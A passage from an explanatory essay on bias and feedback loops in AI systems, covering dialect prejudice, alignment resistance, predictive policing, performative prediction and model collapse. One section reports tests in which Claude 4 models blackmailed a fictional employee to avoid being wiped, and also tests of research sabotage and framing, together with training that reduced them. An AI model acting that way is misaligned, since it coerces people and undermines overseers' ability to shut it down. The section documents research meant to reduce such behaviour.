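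Some of this isn't prejudice, since the most "female" words in the test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which have an ordinary connection with women. But the experiment showed a flaw in how researchers had checked their work. The debiasing method set a word's lean along g to zero, so measuring that lean afterwards was bound to give a good result.

### Judging speakers by dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in language models. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In prompts that never mentioned race, they gave the models tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, and in standard American English. One AAE tweet began "I be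 so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began "I am so happy".

After each tweet, the researchers measured how likely the model was to describe the speaker with a given adjective. For paired tweets, the score is the average of

log [P(adjective | AAE tweet) / P(adjective | standard tweet)]

The score is zero if dialect makes no difference. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the other, the score for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

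Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For several models, the adjectives most strongly linked with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These covert stereotypes most resembled those Americans had expressed about African Americans in a 1933 survey, and were even more negative. When the prompts asked about African Americans openly, the answers were closest to a 2012 survey. The models didn't necessarily learn these stereotypes from 1930s text, since people still mock the dialect online. The comparison is also uneven because the surveys recorded what people were willing to say, and a covert test of the same people might have produced worse results.

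The models also made less favourable decisions about AAE speakers. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. When the speaker was said to have committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard speakers. They matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model favoured from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the models were asked openly about African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. In the covert test, which used dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. Larger models were also less prejudiced in the open test but more prejudiced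 in the covert one.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happens because the people who supply feedback recognise open racism and mark it down, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. So the result shows that the training did not address this prejudice, but not whether better-chosen examples could remove it.

Later tests found the same prejudice in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the paired tweets to test three models from 2024, including DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They generally rated the AAE versions worse, and the gap widened when both versions appeared together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for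 hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank applicants against each other.

In the side-by-side test, naming the dialect often made the gap even larger. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, likewise found that naming a dialect such as Bavarian increased bias more than using it did. Kondapally and colleagues say that this contradicts the earlier study, but Hofmann and colleagues had asked about African Americans as a group, a topic that feedback training had probably covered, whereas these prompts named a way of speaking.

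Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the prejudice more directly, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to give each AAE tweet the scores it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions shrank for about half the traits. When it compared them side by side, the results were mixed, so even training aimed at this exact prejudice didn't fully carry over to a different way of asking the question.

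Fine-tuning may even strengthen some covert associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after its developer fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless. The model agreed with 49.6% of statements linking "black" with bad traits, guilt or weapons before fine-tuning, and with 8.1% afterwards. But when it had to match "black" and "white" with such words, it gave the negative ones to "black" 64.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 91.4% afterwards. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

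They argue that the fine-tuned model treats the ambiguous words as colours, so its training against racism has no effect. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5%. In a smaller model, inserting activations from a passage about race reduced the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. However, prompts explicitly about colours gave 93.6%, almost the same as the ambiguous ones. Part of the effect may therefore come from the old symbolism of black as a colour, which makes these results weaker evidence of racism than the dialect results.

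### Why old behaviour can come back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are "elastic", meaning that after fine-tuning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

The argument treats a model as a way of compressing text. A word to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions mean shorter files. Suppose a model has to compress a huge pretraining dataset D₁ and a small fine-tuning dataset D₂, and someone adds a little new data. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the resulting changes in how well it compresses each dataset. Under the paper's assumptions, these are inversely proportional to the datasets' sizes, so roughly

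|D₁| Δ₁ = |D₂| Δ₂

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning dataset, the fit to the fine-tuning data changes about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. This is because small losses add up over a large dataset. An extra bit per word on a million words takes as much storage as an extra thousandth of a bit per word on a billion. A model with limited capacity therefore saves the most storage by fitting the smaller dataset less closely. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further when pulled.

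The researchers tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved copies of three models at different stages of fine-tuning. Training later copies on the outputs of earlier ones always gave a lower training loss than the reverse, although the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In the second, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

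The theorem doesn't describe ordinary fine-tuning very well. It concerns a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas fine-tuning usually uses only the new data and can cause catastrophic forgetting of what the model learned in pretraining. The second experiment is also a severe test, because unsafe answers teach unsafe behaviour directly. It's surprising that models given extra safe training ended up worse after the unsafe training, but none of the models had more than 13 billion weights, and Ji and colleagues say they haven't tested elasticity over the whole of pretraining and fine-tuning. Their results, and the easy return of removed knowledge after unlearning, are a good reason to recheck fine-tuned behaviour whenever someone trains the model further.

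### Teaching the reasons for an action

The most encouraging evidence comes from an attempt to stop Anthropic's models from blackmailing people in fictional tests. In one test, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that Kyle, an employee, is having an affair and is about to wipe Claude. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude 4's misbehaviour mainly to pretraining. The model's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on the way pretraining text portrays AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

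They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
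| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data, in which the user has to make a decision and the AI only discusses it, worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests improved the test scores but not the audit results. This can be harmful, because it hides a warning sign while the underlying problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

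Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents, the technique that can teach a model a new fact. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Others were stories about AIs that behave well. Many of these stories involved difficult everyday conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large set of both kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

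This is hard to explain if training only masks old behaviour. Three million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining, so the effect of new data must depend on its content as well as its size. But the result doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, who trained their models towards bad behaviour to see whether it would return. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The change also seemed incomplete, since even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

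OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

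On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. But on most of the chat tests, the two sets of documents had similar effects, and both versions with documents did at least as well as the one without. On tests where the models acted as agents, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent in the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

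The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways to identify why their results differed. OpenAI's documents described AIs in fictional dilemmas and gave reasons for the AIs' choices, so including reasons can't be enough by itself. Anthropic's documents also described one particular character in detail, and later chat training may have helped the model apply that description to itself. Each company tested only its own models.

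Kutasov and colleagues call their methods only part of the solution. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models, and have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models become more capable. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. Their tests also can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

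### Who decides what is outdated

None of these experiments can show which dispositions ought to change. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers in one country to judge stereotypes, and compiled their own list of words that are gendered by definition, a choice they call partly subjective. One of their difficult cases is "rabbi". Reform Jewish congregations recognise women as rabbis, but some others don't, so a developer takes a side in a religious disagreement whether they neutralise the word or leave it male.

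The right choice can also depend on what the embedding is for. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend neutral vectors in most cases because biased ones could worsen existing inequalities. For example, a search engine might rank a male computer scientist's page above an otherwise identical page with a woman's name. But a historian who wants to measure the stereotypes in old newspapers needs vectors that still contain those stereotypes.

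As with the hospital's risk score, someone has to choose the training target, and that choice can be easy to miss among technical details. When Kondapally and colleagues trained their model to rate both dialects equally, they used its scores for standard English as the target. They explain that these scores were less negative and that they don't regard standard English as the norm. Using the AAE scores would also have made the ratings equal, but at a more negative level.

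Most people accept that judgements about people need relevant evidence, so calling a stranger lazy because of a dialect is unfair. A developer can defend removing that habit from a model without claiming that newer values are always better. It is much harder to defend training a model to treat one side of a current disagreement about religion or family life as outdated. An old view may be right, and a view may be common in recent text only because the people who hold it write more.

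To produce good training answers, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite its drafts to better fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, misbehaviour after the advice training was 19% instead of about 1%. A model can therefore help improve its successors' conduct, but here people had given it the standard to follow, which is consistent with O'Neil's view that people have to supply the values.

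That standard can itself favour the present. The most effective instructions for writing answers to the test-like dilemmas told Claude to work within established norms, argue openly against unjust rules and leave the final decision to humans. This is a sensible precaution while developers can't be sure a model's values are good. But a model trained the same way in 1900 would have worked within the norms of its time, and any change would have depended on whether people listened to its objections.

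More effective training would make the choice of values more important. The methods that teach a model to give honest advice could also teach it the political views of its owner or a government. If the new values resisted further training, later developers would find them as hard to change as the old ones.

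## When predictions shape the world they predict

Most of the changes discussed so far, such as a new pope or an unusually strong storm, would have happened without any model. Other changes happen because people act on a model's outputs, and the results then become its next training data. In this feedback loop, retraining on new data may not remove an old pattern from the model, because the pattern helped produce that data.

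### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictions can skew police records because officers can only discover crimes in places they visit. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols. They modelled it as an urn in which each ball represents a recorded incident and its colour shows which of two districts the incident came from. Each day, an officer visits the district matching a randomly drawn ball, so a district with more records gets more patrols. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime.

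Suppose crime is equally common in districts A and B, and an officer discovers a crime on 30% of visits to either. District A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The table shows what happens on average if police update their patrols every 100 days.

| Period | Patrols in A and B | Crimes discovered | Total records | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
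| Start | | | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| Days 1–100 | 60 and 40 | 18 and 12 | 78 and 52 | 60% |
| Days 101–200 | 60 and 40 | 18 and 12 | 96 and 64 | 60% |
| Days 201–300 | 60 and 40 | 18 and 12 | 114 and 76 | 60% |

The new data keep confirming the old difference. A's share of patrols fluctuates at first, then settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting records. With starting records of 60 and 40, there is only about a 2% chance that A ends up with half the patrols or fewer. With 6 and 4, the chance is about 25%, so a longer biased history is less likely to be reversed.

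If the crime rates differ, even if they are as close as 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. But at those rates, if each district started with 100 records and no record expired, it would typically take trillions of records before the higher-crime district got nine-tenths of the patrols. With rates this close, the starting records would matter much more in practice. Patrols became concentrated much faster in simulations where old records gradually expired and the crime rates were further apart, with one district getting essentially all of them within 1,000 days.

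Those simulations used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The data are old and are a poor guide to policing in Oakland today, but they show how misleading records can be. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimates based partly on health surveys put their daily drug crimes at 3.69 and 2.36. Patrols sent in proportion to recorded incidents would go to the first district 99% of the time, compared with 61% if they were sent in proportion to estimated crime.

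Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some discoveries before they enter the data, and to discard more of them from the district that gets more patrols. If p is A's share of patrols, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the chances of adding a record on a given day become

A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

The patrol shares now affect both districts equally, so new records arrive in proportion to crime. In the example, the system keeps 40% of the 18 discoveries in A and 60% of the 12 in B, or 7.2 from each. After 100 days, A's share of the records has fallen from 60% to 58.7%, and it keeps moving towards 50%.

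In this model, crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so they weaken the loop but don't remove it. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one district, the correction will preserve that bias.

### Why a stable prediction may not be a good one

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the crime rates. Predictions can also change the outcomes themselves. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(w) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with weights w. Each retraining then chooses

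wₜ₊₁ = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(wₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data its own predictions have influenced gives the same weights. Such a model is the best fit to that data.

Suppose a school predicts which pupils will pass an exam and gives more help to those it expects to succeed. Without the predictions, 70% of the pupils in group A and 30% in group B would pass. A group's pass rate rises by 0.2 points for every point its predicted rate is above 50%, and falls by 0.2 points for every point below. If the school predicts 70% and 30%, the actual rates will be 74% and 26%. Retraining on those results moves them to 74.8% and 25.2%, and further retraining brings them towards 75% and 25%. At that point, an auditor comparing the predictions with the results would find no error, but the school has widened the gap between the groups from 40 points to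 50.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the weights change by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the weights or data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. In the school example, group A's prediction starts 5 points from the stable value and is 1 point away after one retraining and 0.2 points away after two.

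If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. A navigation app might predict a traffic jam, which leads drivers to avoid the road. The road is then empty in the new data, so the retrained app sends everyone back. However, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms reaches stability no matter how the model affects the data. The stable result can be a random mixture of models instead of a single one. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) develops a way to find such mixtures while deploying fewer models.

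But stability is a weak goal, since a stable model may not even have the lowest possible loss. A different model might produce data that are easier to predict. In the school, predictions of 83% and 17% would have a slightly lower average squared error than the stable ones (0.183 against 0.188), although the actual pass rates would be about 77% and 23%. These predictions are less accurate estimates of the pass rates, but they move the rates closer to 100% and 0%, which makes each pupil's result easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the lowest-loss model are close when predictions have little effect on the data and the loss has a suitable shape. Neither model is necessarily good for the pupils, since the loss measures only prediction error.

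### Language models trained on their own text

Language models create a similar loop when people publish model outputs online and developers collect those pages as training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of the web pages a crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Since January 2025, this share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share ranged from 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as the Internet Archive, to 27.5% on the least connected ones.

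*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that models get worse when each one learns from text generated by the last, a process called model collapse. Rare cases are lost first. A word that makes up one in every million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million. If it is absent, a model that estimates word frequencies from that sample alone can't generate it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. New terms would be at particular risk, since most of them are rare at first.

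Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million weights, fine-tuned first on Wikipedia articles and then on text from earlier generations of itself. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

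Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They worked out the difference for linear models. If E is the first model's error, the error after n generations is

Replacing the data: E × n

Accumulating the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10E if new data replace the old and 1.55E if the data accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64E. Small language models trained on children's stories also avoided collapse when the data accumulated. Image models deteriorated much more slowly with accumulation than with replacement, but they still lost details such as people's glasses.

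The two sides partly mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't count a model as collapsed if it gets somewhat worse and then stops getting worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data. A survey, *Context Collapse* (2026), describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stops a model from improving. There is good evidence that keeping the original data prevents models from getting worse and worse, but that doesn't mean generated text is harmless.

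Models still need new text to keep up with changes, but Visokay and colleagues warn that older models increasingly influence the style and norms of that text.

### Whether users and models can lock in a belief

People can also pick up ideas from a chatbot and repeat them to each other, so a model can influence a community without any retraining, as *Technohybridism* (2026) points out. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model learns what its users believe and repeats it to them, and they treat the answer as independent support. The next model then learns from users who are more confident. The paper argues that this loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

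In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps collecting honest evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as their own. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, counting the same opinions repeatedly raises confidence faster than new evidence can correct it. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With a billion chatbot users, much smaller weights would be enough, but only if the AI gives each person the same weight however many there are. If the AI takes an average instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

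Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process, using a small OpenAI model to play both 100 people and an authority that summarised their views. Opinions ended up near one extreme on all four topics, which came from an online debate forum. But the same model played everyone, so the agreement may partly reflect its tendencies.

Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from a year of ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages and found that the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a new version of the model. Over the whole period, however, variety fell for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence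 preliminary. People could also discuss a narrower range of subjects without holding false beliefs that nobody can dislodge. A better test would randomly assign people to different chatbots for months, then measure how readily each group changed its mind when shown new evidence.

### Narrower science from more productive scientists

There is also evidence of narrowing in science, though most of it involves older kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But on a map of papers by subject, samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than equally large samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same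 AI study were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI study, which suggests that fewer of them built on each other's work.

Data availability seems to be a major reason. AI methods work best where many examples already exist, so scientists who use them concentrate on well-documented problems. This could keep research on old subjects even if every model were accurate and none trained on its own output. But Hao and colleagues can't fully establish cause and effect, and scientists who choose AI may differ from others in ways that the records don't show.

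*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of individual papers. It analysed more than a million publications and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Its measures combine novelty with citations, so a fashion for citing AI papers could account for some of the difference. Papers that applied existing AI tools mainly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new terms. The two studies are compatible because individual AI papers can be more original than average even if, as a group, they concentrate on fewer subjects.

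### Véliz's claim that people produce the future

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) that predictions about society often contain hidden commands. If people believe a technology executive who says that a product will take over the world, they may buy it and make the prediction come true. She thinks they can also refuse to buy it, as people did with earlier smart glasses, which failed.

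In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her book *Prophecy*, Véliz contrasts this with weather forecasts, which don't affect whether it rains. She argues that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because "we are determining what they will do". Her extreme example is a prisoner, whose location tomorrow is easy to predict because someone else has decided it.

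The school example supports her, since the predictions with the lowest loss were the ones that pushed pupils' results further apart. The policing example fits less well, because the patrols produced a misleading record while the crime rates stayed the same. It also shows a limit to refusal, since residents who disbelieve the prediction will still get the extra patrols unless the police stop believing it.

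Véliz's claim about accuracy is too strong as a general rule. A model that predicts illness from medical records can improve because it uses a better target, without making anyone ill. Predictions about people can also prevent the outcomes they predict. The navigation app's predicted jam disappears because drivers believe the prediction, and Véliz describes how Muhammad Ali's prediction that he would easily beat Joe Frazier drove Frazier to fight harder and win.

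She is more persuasive about predictions that prevent anyone from finding out they were wrong. Test audiences disliked the sitcom *Seinfeld*, and it survived only because one executive at the network supported it. If the network had dropped it, no ratings would have contradicted the forecast. Ensign and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where an algorithm gets feedback only on the people a company hires. Human forecasters cause this problem too, but one widely used model could repeat the same mistake at many companies.

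*Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review in The Philosopher, objects to Véliz's premise that statements about the future are never factual, since it already seems true that two plus two will equal four tomorrow. Véliz's argument about influence doesn't need that premise. Even if there is already a fact about whether a pupil will pass, the prediction may be one of its causes.

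This makes her claim easier to test than Öhman's argument about beginning, which doesn't depend on people's outcomes. The school could make predictions for every pupil but hide a random half of the predictions from teachers. If 70% of group A's pupils passed when their predictions were hidden and 75% passed when teachers could see them, showing teachers the predictions would have raised the group's pass rate by 5 percentage points.
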